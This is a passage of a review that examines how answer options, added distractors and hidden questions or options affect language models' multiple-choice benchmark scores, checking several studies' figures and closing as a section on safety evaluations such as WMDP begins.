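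Claude Opus 4.6 kept the old answer more often than two Mistral models, which did so in 50% and 49% of cases. The paper also suggests from this that more capable models are more confidently wrong on this test, but Claude knew the old answer more often to begin with, scoring 78% on the original questions against 61% and 60% for the Mistral models. Dividing the rate at which each model kept the old answer by its original accuracy gives 82%, 82% and 81%. This calculation is rough, since a model can also pick the old answer on a question it first got wrong, but it gives no sign that Claude was more likely to keep answers it knew. Counting only questions that each model had already answered correctly, as Kim and Jung did, would have avoided the problem.

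## Adding more wrong options

Researchers can also keep the correct answer and add more wrong ones. Guessing and elimination then become less useful, so a model that relies on them should lose accuracy. But almost any test-taker would lose some accuracy on a longer list, which makes these experiments hard to interpret.

### MMLU-Pro and its successor

The best-known benchmark with longer option lists is *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024). It has 12,032 questions, 83% of them with ten options instead of MMLU's four. Models scored 16 to 33 points lower on it than on MMLU, but the extra distractors don't explain the whole drop. The researchers also removed 5,886 MMLU questions that most of a panel of eight small models had answered correctly, and added harder problems from other sources. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, point out that this design cannot separate the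 effect of more options from that of harder questions.

A later experiment in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much the number of options matters. It used MMLU-Pro questions shortened by removing distractors at random. Two small models trained on lists of every length scored about 13 and 16 points lower on the same questions with ten options than with four. For models like these, the longer list alone could account for a large part of the drop.

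Longer lists also make it more likely that a second option is correct. Reviewers of MMLU-Pro flagged 2,266 cases in which an option meant to be wrong was right.

The benchmark is now easier for the best models. In 2024, the top model, GPT-4o, scored 72.6% overall and 76.1% in mathematics. GPT-5 has since scored 98.3% on Kim and Jung's filtered set of the benchmark's mathematics questions.

*MMLU-Pro+* (Taghanaki, Khani and Khasahmadi, 2024) adds options of the form "Both X and Y are correct" to about two-thirds of its questions. In 3,718 of these, X and Y are both correct because GPT-4o wrote a second correct answer. In the other 4,153, at least one is wrong. One question asks what number multiplied by 4 equals 36, and its options include 9, 36/4 and "Both 9 and 36/4 are correct". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview chose the combined option, while the other four models chose 9.

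The researchers propose two measures. The *shortcut selection ratio* is the share of questions with two correct answers on which a model keeps its original choice, calculated separately for right and wrong choices. The *correct pair identification ratio* divides the number of true pairs a model chooses by the number of false pairs it chooses. It ranged from 2.80 for Llama 3.1 405B to 10.26 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

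The first measure is weak evidence of a shortcut. Someone who works out that the answer is 9 and picks 9 has solved the problem, but has missed a convention about which correct option to choose. A model can also do better on this measure by favoring "both" options. Llama had one of the lower shortcut ratios but chose false pairs the most relative to true ones, so the two measures are more informative together.

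Taghanaki and colleagues also report that o1-preview had the smallest average drop from MMLU-Pro, at 7.5 points. This can't be right, because their table shows o1-preview dropping at least 7.7 points in every subject. Claude's drop of 8.5 points appears to be the smallest.

### Why accuracy should fall anyway

A model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest will score 70% with four options and 64% with ten, because fewer guesses succeed. The chance-corrected score removes this effect.

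It does not remove errors that accumulate with each extra comparison. Suppose a model compares the correct answer with every distractor, and each distractor independently has a 2% chance of winning. The model is right only if the correct answer beats all k − 1 distractors:

accuracy = 0.98^(k − 1).

That gives 94% with four options, 83% with ten and 14% with 100. The score falls by 80 points even though the model's method and its accuracy on each comparison stay the same.

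The independence assumption doesn't account for some questions being harder than others. If a model always fails on 6% of the questions and never on the rest, it will score 94% however many distractors researchers add. Distractors also differ, and a few strong ones may cause most of the errors. A model that first calculates that Mia has 57 pencils left and then looks for 57 among the options is unlikely to choose any other number. But a long list may be harder to read, which could make each comparison less reliable.

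Khan and colleagues tested whether errors on different wrong options are independent, using Laya, a small network that takes a text and a list of options and gives each option a probability. Laya is not a chat model and the test texts were synthetic, so the exact figures may not carry over. In a version they had trained further, the correct option got a higher probability than the wrong one in about 97.5% of one-on-one comparisons. If errors were independent, the correct option would come out ahead in all 23 one-on-one comparisons for only 56% of 24-option lists. It did so for 75% of the lists, because the errors were concentrated on the same questions. When all 24 options were shown together, accuracy was 80%.

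They found that a simple rule described the decline better:

odds of a correct answer ∝ 1 / (k − 1)^c,

with c between 0.68 and 0.88. With c = 0.75, a model that scores 94% with four options would score 78% with 24, compared with 63% under independence. The rule predicted accuracy well up to 24 options but missed by 5 to 11 points on longer lists from a more varied pool.

### Adding medical distractors one at a time

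To isolate the effect of a longer list of options, researchers have to keep everything else the same. Medmarks shuffled the options and added one in the same step, so its results can't separate the two effects. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reduced medical exam questions to the correct answer and one wrong option, then restored the other wrong options one by one. It tested 17 models on three question sets. The table shows accuracy on MedQA, in percent, when the models answered directly. The last column gives chance-corrected scores.

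| Model | 2 options | 3 options | 4 options | 5 options | Corrected, 2 to 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.5 | 93.2 | 92.2 | 90.5 | 0.91 to 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.9 | 81.8 | 79.1 | 73.6 | 0.76 to 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 35.8 | 29.4 | 24.7 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Average of 17 models | 76.6 | 67.5 | 62.0 | 57.4 | 0.53 to 0.47 |
| Blind guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 0 to 0 |

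Guo, Yan and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble finding the right answer as wrong options are added, and that larger models are less affected. Much of the difference between larger and smaller models arises because guesses are less likely to be right when there are more options. Gemma 3 1B lost 27 points, but random guessing would lose 30. After correction for chance, the average decline is small, and GPT-5.2's is smaller still. Asking for a chain of thought had little effect on how much accuracy models lost with each added option.

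The number of distractors mattered more when "none of the above" replaced the correct answer. On real cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" 83.8% of the time against one distractor, 63.0% against two and 50.7% against three. The researchers interpret this as a growing reluctance to abstain, but GPT-5.2 could produce nearly the same numbers by picking second-best answers. Each case asks what the doctor should do next, so a distractor may also be a reasonable step. Suppose that half the cases contain one distractor that GPT-5.2 finds acceptable and picks whenever it appears, and that it otherwise chooses "none of the above". If the test keeps one of the three distractors at random, the acceptable one appears a third of the time in those cases. If it keeps two, the acceptable one appears two-thirds of the time. GPT-5.2 would then choose "none of the above" in about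 83%, 67% and 50% of all cases with one, two and three distractors. The researchers did not examine how close each distractor was to the correct answer, so they can't rule this out.

### One hundred Korean sentences

Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked five models to find the one Korean sentence in a list that had a spelling or spacing error. They used the same 30 faulty sentences at every list length, placing each among 3 to 99 correct ones. They made 1,000 random lists for each combination of faulty sentence and list length. Three spell checkers had to agree on whether a sentence was right or wrong.

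The researchers also varied the difficulty of the distractors. One pool contained only simpler sentences, and the other also included longer, more complex ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Simple, 4 options | Simple, 100 options | Mixed, 4 options | Mixed, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 71.7 |
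| A.X 4.0 | 97.7 | 95.1 | 89.0 | 56.6 |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 98.9 | 80.0 | 92.6 | 21.2 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 99.8 | 71.4 | 81.2 | 14.0 |

(Another table in the paper gives 82.7% instead of 85.7% for Gemini 3 Pro.) The choice of distractors mattered as much as their number. With 100 options, HyperCLOVA X scored 80% when the distractors came from one pool and 21% when they came from the other.

Longer lists also make longer prompts, so Lee and Son padded the prompts with irrelevant text, symbols or lists, bringing four-option prompts to roughly the length of 100-option ones. They report mostly stable results and conclude that the models struggled mainly with comparing the sentences, not with prompt length. But on simple lists of 100 sentences, English padding lowered HyperCLOVA X's accuracy by as much as 48 points and EXAONE's by 19, while neither Gemini model lost more than about one point from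 any padding.

Lee and Son take high scores on short lists as a possible sign of shortcuts. That inference is weak for this task because a model can't work out the answer from the question alone and has to proofread every sentence. A list of 100 options therefore requires 25 times as much proofreading as a list of four, with more chances for a false alarm.

### Up to 640 candidates

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) covered more kinds of tasks, including choosing a relevant passage, a medical diagnosis or a subject category. Most of the lists had 5 to 160 candidates. Over that range, on 1,000 passage-selection questions based on HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 95.3% to 62.2%, and Qwen3-30B's from 99.3% to 91.2%.

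The diagnosis task went up to 640 candidates and also included GPT-5.4, which scored 98.5% with five candidates, 77.5% with 160, 68.0% with 320 and 49.0% with 640. The three open models each scored 9% or less with 640 candidates.

As a control for prompt length, these researchers also added irrelevant text. An extra 7,520 tokens raised Llama's accuracy by 1.5 points on the passage task but lowered it by 8.5 points on diagnosis. The padding added only about half the length of a full 160-candidate prompt, so it could not rule out an effect of longer prompts. Better evidence comes from classifying scientific papers, where the options were so short that a prompt with 160 candidates was only about 1,400 tokens long, and accuracy still fell. In another control, lengthening the distractors did not consistently produce the same decline as adding candidates. The researchers did not vary how closely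 the distractors resembled the correct answer.

As the list grew, models more often chose options near the top. With 160 possible diagnoses, 81% of Llama's choices were in the first fifth of the list, although the correct answers were spread evenly. Numbering the options backward didn't change this pattern, so it was due to their position in the list rather than their low numbers.

Lin and colleagues showed Llama several shuffled lists and then had it choose among the options it had picked from them. They report that this raised its accuracy on the passage task with 160 candidates from 57.5% to 76.5%. But elsewhere they give an average of 54.4% for what appears to be the same method and setting, which would be no improvement. Splitting the list into small groups and holding several rounds gave 71.0% but required 42 model calls per question.

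### When does a drop suggest a shortcut?

The two simple models described earlier give a rough baseline for these results. One assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses, and the other assumes that each distractor independently has the same chance of drawing the test-taker away from the correct answer. The table shows the accuracy each assumption predicts for a long list of options, calculated from each language model's accuracy on a short list. All scores are percentages.

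| Model and task | Options | Short list | Long list if it knows or guesses | Long list if errors are independent | Long list, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on mixed lists, MMLU-Pro | 4 to 10 | 70.2 | 64.3 | 34.6 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2, MedQA | 2 to 5 | 95.5 | 92.8 | 83.2 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, mixed sentences | 4 to 100 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 67.4 | 85.7 |
| HyperCLOVA X, mixed sentences | 4 to 100 | 92.6 | 90.2 | 7.8 | 21.2 |
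| EXAONE 4.0, simple sentences | 4 to 100 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 94.5 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, passages | 5 to 160 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 14.8 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5.4, diagnosis | 5 to 640 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 8.9 | 49.0 |

Six of the seven results lie between the two predictions, so those six drops can be explained without a change of method. Even GPT-5.4's fall to 49% is smaller than independent errors would produce, though that prediction is very rough because it is based on only three mistakes in 200 short-list questions.

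EXAONE's result on simple sentences is the exception. Its accuracy dropped far more on long lists than its near-perfect short-list score would suggest, and it fell by about six points for every ten places the faulty sentence moved down the list. Long lists caused trouble for this model, but its sensitivity to padding suggests that it may have had difficulty keeping track of the list.

The location of a model's wrong answers can be more informative than the size of the drop in its score. On the mixed lists of 100, HyperCLOVA X picked one of the first ten sentences 53 percentage points more often than the faulty sentence was there. Lee and Son call this a fallback to position. However, early mistakes don't prove that a model has stopped reading the content, because a model that proofreads from the top and stops at the first suspicious sentence would also make most of its mistakes early. If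 it caught every real error but wrongly stopped at 5% of the correct sentences, it would score 93% with four options and 20% with 100, and 71% of its choices on the lists of 100 would be in the first 20 places. HyperCLOVA X's figures were 93%, 21% and 71%. The match is poorer at 50 options, where this rule gives 37% and the model scored about 52%, so a fixed rate of false alarms can't be the full explanation.

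A better test, which none of these studies ran, would start with questions that a model can solve in the free-response format, then add wrong options that no one who had solved the question would choose. If a model can calculate that Mia has 57 pencils left, adding 3, 33 and 45 to the options shouldn't change its answer. If it starts choosing those numbers, it must be doing something different when it sees options.

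Guo, Ge and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 and human checkers read the reasoning in responses and look for those that reached the correct option through flawed reasoning. These made up 24.1% of the sample with two options and 9.5% with ten. This is more direct evidence that flawed reasoning is more likely to earn credit when there are fewer options, although some of the difference arises because a guess is more likely to be right with two options than with ten.

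### Practice with one list length

Guo, Ge and colleagues focused mainly on training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In this case, the model earned a reward for choosing the correct option. They trained each model on MMLU-Pro questions with a fixed number of options, then tested it on new questions with different numbers of options. The table gives accuracy in percent.

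| Model | Options in training | Tested with 2 options | Tested with 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 80.3 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 77.0 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2 | 77.6 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 10 | 68.7 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No extra training | 81.9 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 86.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 83.8 | 67.9 |

All three models did better on two-option questions after training with two options than after training with ten, and the reverse was true on ten-option questions. Llama always did best when trained with the same number of options as the test, while Qwen2-7B followed this pattern less exactly. If training with ten options simply taught better reasoning, it should have produced better results on both tests.

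Training and testing with different numbers of options doesn't necessarily make a model worse than it was before training. Qwen2.5-14B improved on two-option questions even after training with ten options, but training with two options barely improved its results on ten-option questions.

Part of the cause may be a bias toward certain letters. After training with two options, Llama and Qwen2-7B chose A and B too often on ten-option questions, even though the correct answers were spread evenly over all ten letters. Training with ten options made their choices nearly even. Training with a mix of option counts gave results close to those of the best single count, and it doesn't require knowing the test format in advance.

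Familiarity with a format can therefore change a score by several points even when the underlying questions are the same. Tam and colleagues similarly found that a little practice with "none of the above" doubled a model's accuracy on questions where that was the correct answer. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) adds distractors to MMLU-Pro to move its questions further from what models have seen in training. Few models are likely to have practiced choosing among 100 or 640 options, so some of their losses on such lists may come from unfamiliarity with the format, which training could reduce without teaching them anything new about the subject.

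## Hiding the question, or hiding the options

The alterations so far keep both the question and the options, but researchers can also remove one of them. Hiding the question shows how much the options alone reveal about the answer. Hiding the options forces the model to write its own answer, and the drop in accuracy gives a first estimate of how much the options were helping.

### Choosing an answer without the question

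Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models the answer options from three tests without the questions. The tests were MMLU, the school science test ARC, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. The prompts included 5 to 25 solved examples, also without questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always picking the letter that is most often correct.

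The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where Llama 2 70B scored 58.5%, 33 points above the baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a model may be able to tell them apart by style alone.

The researchers then looked for an explanation, starting with memorization. They kept the questions but made the options useless by printing the correct answer beside all four letters, printing nothing beside them, or removing the list. Only a model that had memorized the right letter could do well, and the models almost never beat the baseline. This is good evidence against memorized letters but weaker evidence against memorized answers, because a model that remembers "57" but not "B" can't choose between four copies of 57.

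Next, they asked the models to judge each option on its own as true or false. A model that accepted only the correct option got full credit, one that also accepted one wrong option got half, and one that rejected everything got a quarter, as if it had guessed. On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than when the models saw all the options together, so the models must have been comparing options, for example by noticing that three numbers are odd and one is even.

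A model can also use the answer options to work out the question. When the researchers asked models to write a likely question and then answer it, accuracy on ARC and MMLU was about the same as with the options alone. Substituting an unrelated question from the test gave worse results in 11 of 12 cases. The researchers also read some of the questions Llama 2 guessed for ARC. Of 43 answerable ones that had led it to the correct answer, 42% meant the same as the original, though none had the same wording.

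### What reasoning adds when the question is missing

If models succeed by thinking about the list of options, reasoning models might do much better. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, 2025) tested 12 models with and without reasoning on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. When models saw only the options, reasoning raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test. When they also saw the question, it helped in 27 combinations according to the paper's introduction and 25 according to its results section.

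GPT-5 answered 55.7% of ARC questions correctly when it saw only the answer options. When the researchers raised GPT-5 Mini's effort setting, it wrote longer chains of thought, but its options-only accuracy rose only slightly.

The results on SuperGPQA are more worrying. Without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored almost as well with the question hidden as with it visible, so cues in the options could account for most of their ordinary scores. Reasoning widened the gap between the two scores, which suggests that it helped the models use the question.

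One of the researchers sorted 180 chains of thought from ARC by strategy. Some relied on shallow cues, including one that picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, described what several options had in common or guessed the missing question. Shallow cues appeared more often in failures than in successes.

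When a model guessed the question and chose the correct option, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, its guess matched only 9% and 13% of the time. Much of this difference would arise even if guessing the question did not lead the model to the answer. A model could choose an option for some other reason and then write a question to suit it, and that question would resemble the original far more often if the option happened to be correct.

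A chain of thought may also leave out what determined the answer. When Balepur and colleagues checked for this, GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time, and the models' reasoning referred to hints that the researchers had planted in the options. These results make the chains of thought useful evidence, though the researchers call it soft.

One of their examples shows how such evidence can improve an item. The hidden question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer, the car engine, because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

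### Is guessing the question a fault?

Balepur and colleagues argue that a high options-only score isn't always a flaw. A student with partial knowledge also uses the options to make an informed guess, and inferring the hidden question from the options can require the knowledge the test is supposed to measure.

Balepur and colleagues have since built this idea into BenchMarker, a tool for finding flaws in benchmarks. In one item, the correct answer is a soda can, and the other options include Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could choose the can because soda is the only drink, or it could infer that the question is about recycling. Balepur and colleagues count only the first as a shortcut. Their tool has three leading models answer each item without seeing the question and then guess what the question was. It flags an item if the majority answer is right but the guessed question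 doesn't match the original.

This rule lowers the share of items with a shortcut from 83% to 6% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The tool flags 12% of the items in MMLU and 31% of those in HellaSwag. Across the 12 benchmarks examined, ten models averaged 77% on both flagged and unflagged items when they could see the questions, so the shortcuts don't seem to have raised ordinary scores much.

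The 6% is probably too low, however. A model that picks the correct option because of a shallow cue and then invents a question to fit it will be counted as having inferred the question. So will a model that remembers the item, and the researchers found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, treat the same ability as a possible sign of memorization. They showed 12 models the options from 2,576 medical exam questions and asked for the missing questions. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, matched the original question 26.8% of the time, and the worst 9.3%. But their own checks suggest inference more than memorization. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 of the matches and judged that 107 could be worked out from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. None contained a distinctive detail of the original, though this is weaker evidence because the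 prompt had discouraged models from inventing details about patients.

Whether the guess counts as a fault depends on what the score is for. Inferring a hidden question from four options is a form of reasoning, not just pattern matching. But a doctor or lawyer needs an answer to a particular question. If a model can pass an exam without reading the questions, its score is weak evidence that it can answer a given question, even if passing this way takes skill. Options-only accuracy doesn't show that a model ignores the question when it can see it.

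### Reasoning before or after the options appear

Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, varying when the models could use the answer options. The table shows the main conditions.

| While reasoning, the model sees | It then answers with | How the options can help |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | Its own answer | They can't |
| The question only, with the options added afterward | A letter, at once | It can match its result to the list |
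| The question and the options | A letter | It can also eliminate options, test them or use cues |
| The options only | A letter | It can use cues or guess the question |

When a model sees the options matters because they can change how it solves the problem. In the pencil problem, a model that sees the options while reasoning can add the 15 pencils that Mia gave away to each option and check which total equals six full boxes. A model that has already calculated 56 before seeing them can only choose the nearest number, 57. For reasoning models, picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which the options turned a wrong answer into a right one.

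The researchers report that the larger models scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning than when they had to write their own answers, and that the difference was even greater for reasoning models. But o3 can't have gained that much, because it scored 77.3% without options and could gain at most 22.7 points.

Some of the increase comes from lucky guesses. As with longer lists, the baseline is someone who knows a share F of the answers and guesses the rest from k options, with an expected accuracy of

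F + (1 − F)/k.

Raman and colleagues use a model's accuracy without options as F and subtract this expected score from its accuracy with options, A. They call the difference *exploitation*:

E = A − [F + (1 − F)/k].

If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly without seeing the options, guessing among four options on the rest should bring it to 60 + 40/4 = 70%. If it scores 85%, the excess is 15 points. Of every 100 questions, it couldn't answer 40 without the options. It got 25 of these right with them, while guessing would have given it 10.

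Not everything this formula measures should be called "exploitation". A model that knows enough to eliminate two of the four options on those 40 questions would get 20 right by guessing between the other two, and have an excess of 10 points, without using any flaw in the test. Some of the excess may also arise because recognizing an answer is easier than producing it.

Strict grading can raise the result too. The researchers' program compared numbers and formulas, so it might have rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, which would lower F. The researchers did remove questions that refer to their own options, which cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130.

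The largest possible excess also shrinks as models improve. With four options, o3's excess could be at most 17 points, because it already answered most questions correctly without seeing the options. A small excess may therefore mean only that a model had little to gain.

The options alone helped reasoning models most. With the question hidden, the weakest reasoning model beat the strongest non-reasoning model, and Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above guessing. This is compatible with the modest effect of reasoning that Balepur and colleagues found. They turned reasoning on and off in the same models, whereas Raman and colleagues compared different models, which may also differ in knowledge and training.

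Models could also combine the options with the question. After accounting for what they could do with the options alone, all but one of the models compared did better when they saw the options while reasoning than when they reasoned before seeing the options and then chose a letter. The comparison left out most reasoning models because they can't answer with a single letter and start reasoning again once the options appear. It included Qwen3 models because their thinking mode can be switched off when they choose a letter.

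Harder distractors did not solve the problem. Reasoning models gained more from the ten-option lists in MMLU-Pro than other models did from the four-option lists in MMLU, even after correction for guessing.

Replacing an option with "none of the above" (NOTA) seemed to work better. Raman and colleagues replaced the correct answer in one question out of k and a random distractor in the rest. With the questions hidden, reasoning models' average lead over other models shrank from 12.63 points to 5.29.

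Much of that reduction may come from reasoning models choosing NOTA too often. They chose it 56% of the time, although it was correct in only 25% of cases, and their chains of thought suggest that they often took the task for a trick question. If they chose NOTA without any idea of when it was correct, those answers would be right about as often as a guess. Only the other 44% of their answers could then contribute to their lead, which would be 5.6 points (44% of 12.63). This calculation is rough, partly because it ignores the other models' weaker tendency to choose NOTA, but it means the smaller lead doesn't show that NOTA removed the cues.

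The habit was weaker when the models reasoned about the question first. DeepSeek-R1-70B then chose NOTA on 58% of the questions where NOTA was correct and 6% of those where it wasn't.

### The Ukrainian judges' examination

One way to deal with items that can be answered without the question is to delete them. Ovcharov tried this in August 2026 with 11,990 four-option items from the examination for Ukrainian appeal court judges. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each item's options eight times, in random orders and without the question, and rejected the item if Haiku chose the correct answer at least five times. Random guessing would reach that threshold on 2.7% of items.

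Haiku's successes were concentrated on certain items. It chose the correct option all eight times on 1,419 items, while guessing would be expected to do so on fewer than one. It wasn't simply recognizing quotations from the law. A search of 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation found the wording of the correct option for 58% of items, but it also found the wording of 44% of the distractors. Choosing an option only when it was the sole match gave the right answer on 12.8% of items.

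The filter left 8,128 items. Haiku scored 20.4% on these without the questions, down from 38.3% on the full set. But GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%.

Before comparing models, Ovcharov corrected for position habits. The correct answers in the filtered set were at A, B, C and D in 29.0%, 24.5%, 24.1% and 22.3% of items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose those letters 8%, 20%, 30% and 42% of the time. If its choices had nothing to do with the content, its expected accuracy would be

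0.08 × 29.0 + 0.20 × 24.5 + 0.30 × 24.1 + 0.42 × 22.3 = 23.8%.

It scored 32.0%, so about eight points came from the content of the options. The table gives the same calculation, in percent and percentage points, for several models, including three that Ovcharov added in November.

| Model | Options-only accuracy | Expected from position habit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 25.0 | 26.5 |
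| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 24.4 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 23.8 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4 | 24.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 28.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4 | 24.7 | −4.3 |

Haiku's low score doesn't mean that the remaining options contain no cues. Ovcharov kept the items on which Haiku tended to prefer a distractor, so it was bound to do badly on them. Ten of the 12 models in the original comparison agreed with Haiku's choices 42% to 53% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their choices were unrelated. Testing only models like these would have made the filter look successful. By contrast, GPT-5.6 agreed with Haiku only 35% of the time.

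The filter identified items that were easy to guess. On a sample of the items it rejected, 11 of the 12 models scored between 52% and 79% without the questions. But the filter missed some items that a stronger model could guess.

Memory is another possible explanation, because the examination has been public since July 2024. Ovcharov hid one distractor at a time and asked models to supply its wording, which nobody could derive from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact text in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they may have seen some of the items. Neither model was more likely to find the key on those items than on others. But there were few such items, and for Gemini the result is compatible with anything from a 20-point disadvantage to a 14-point advantage. Ovcharov reports no such test for GPT-5.6, which had the largest excess.

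Rewriting the distractors didn't produce neutral items either. Ovcharov replaced them with correct answers to other questions, so every option was a true statement of law. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy when it wasn't shown the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8% on 197 items. The new distractors resembled one another, and the key differed from them.

Ovcharov overstates the problem in calling the new set just as exploitable because someone could reverse the model's preferences. Avoiding Sonnet's choice and guessing among the other three options would give (100 − 16.8)/3 = 27.7%, less than three points above chance. But someone who noticed that the correct answer was the odd one out could do better.

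The same test showed no leak in LEXam, a set of Swiss university law exams. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 both scored 22.8% on its 1,655 four-option items without the questions, compared with 64.2% and 80.8% with them. LEXam's questions contain numbered statements, and its options are combinations such as "i and iii", so the options alone contain no legal claim to judge. A guesser could still favor statements that appear in several options, but neither model gained anything this way.

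This comparison involves only two exams, but the explanation is convincing. The format that protects LEXam won't suit every subject. It also adds a step where a model that has identified the true statements can still choose the wrong combination. Ovcharov suggests that anyone filtering a test should use several models from different companies and accept that fewer items will remain.

Nobody tested people on the judges' examination with the questions hidden. A Ukrainian lawyer might also recognize many of the correct options, in which case the leak would be evidence more about how examiners write wrong options than about language models.

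### Medical questions without their options

In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal also gave their 12 models the medical questions without the options. Average accuracy for the same models on the same 2,576 questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a set of practice questions for American licensing exams. They left out a fourth test, PubMedQA, because its answers are always yes, no or maybe.

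Claude Sonnet 5 graded the written answers by comparing them with the listed correct answer. It accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one. A veterinarian reviewed 50 of its decisions, agreed with 49, including all 25 rejections, and called the other borderline.

These checks make a badly faulty grader unlikely, but they don't rule out a few points of error. If 10% of all rejections were wrong, a sample of 25 would still contain no mistakes about 7% of the time. Correcting all the wrong rejections would raise average accuracy by about five points. The reviewer also saw Claude's decision and its reason before judging. The paper mentions a more lenient grading rubric but gives no scores for it.

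A larger problem is that some questions don't have a single answer without their options. One asks, "Which of the following is a tool used in gene editing?" The listed answer is CRISPR. A model that wrote TALENs, another gene-editing tool, would also be right, but its answer wouldn't match. Another asks for "the true statement" about a particular tooth. Raman and colleagues filtered out questions of this kind, whereas the medical study used every question in its three sets. Its 50.9% therefore partly measures how often a model names the answer the examiner had in mind.

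Even at face value, part of the drop comes from ordinary guessing rather than exploitation. A test-taker who knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 63.2% with four options. That accounts for 12 points of the drop. The other 19 include partial knowledge and any grading errors as well as exploitation.

The researchers' records show that the models wrote much less when the options changed, although the researchers say that nothing else about the models or questions changed. The average number of tokens per question, including the prompt, fell to about a third. The table gives accuracy in percent and approximate token counts, calculated from the study's totals. The counts with options also cover PubMedQA.

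| Model | Tokens per question, with options | Tokens per question, without | Accuracy with options | Accuracy without | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,600 | 490 | 89.8 | 65.9 | 23.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 2,600 | 1,950 | 89.6 | 60.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 5,700 | 530 | 83.3 | 46.5 | 36.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 1,600 | 180 | 86.1 | 48.5 | 37.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 1,800 | 210 | 78.8 | 38.8 | 40.0 |

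The three models whose accuracy fell most also had the largest relative drops in tokens, to about a tenth of the original number. Only the two MedGemma models have special medical training, and the researchers suggest that such training makes models rely more on the options. But the questions average 82 words, so a total of about 200 tokens leaves MedGemma little room to reason. It may have done worse because it answered almost immediately. Asking every model for the same kind of reasoning in both formats would show how much of the drop comes from the missing options.

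Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones than they are. The larger model from each company led the smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without. Guessing also explains this narrower gap in the raw scores, because weaker models have more questions left to guess. Correcting the multiple-choice scores for chance widens the gap to 10.1/0.75 = 13.5 points, almost exactly the gap without options.

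## Option effects in safety evaluations

Safety researchers also use multiple-choice tests to check whether a language model has dangerous knowledge. A high score on these tests is a warning sign, but a cue in the options can make a harmless model look dangerous, and a model that mishandles the format can look safer than it is.

The main test of this kind is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), from 2024. According to *ICCU* (2026), it has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. It is called a proxy because its biology questions cover harmless knowledge close to the hazardous kind. Researchers use WMDP to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a model has and to check *unlearning*, the attempt to remove such knowledge after training.

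### Cues in the biology questions

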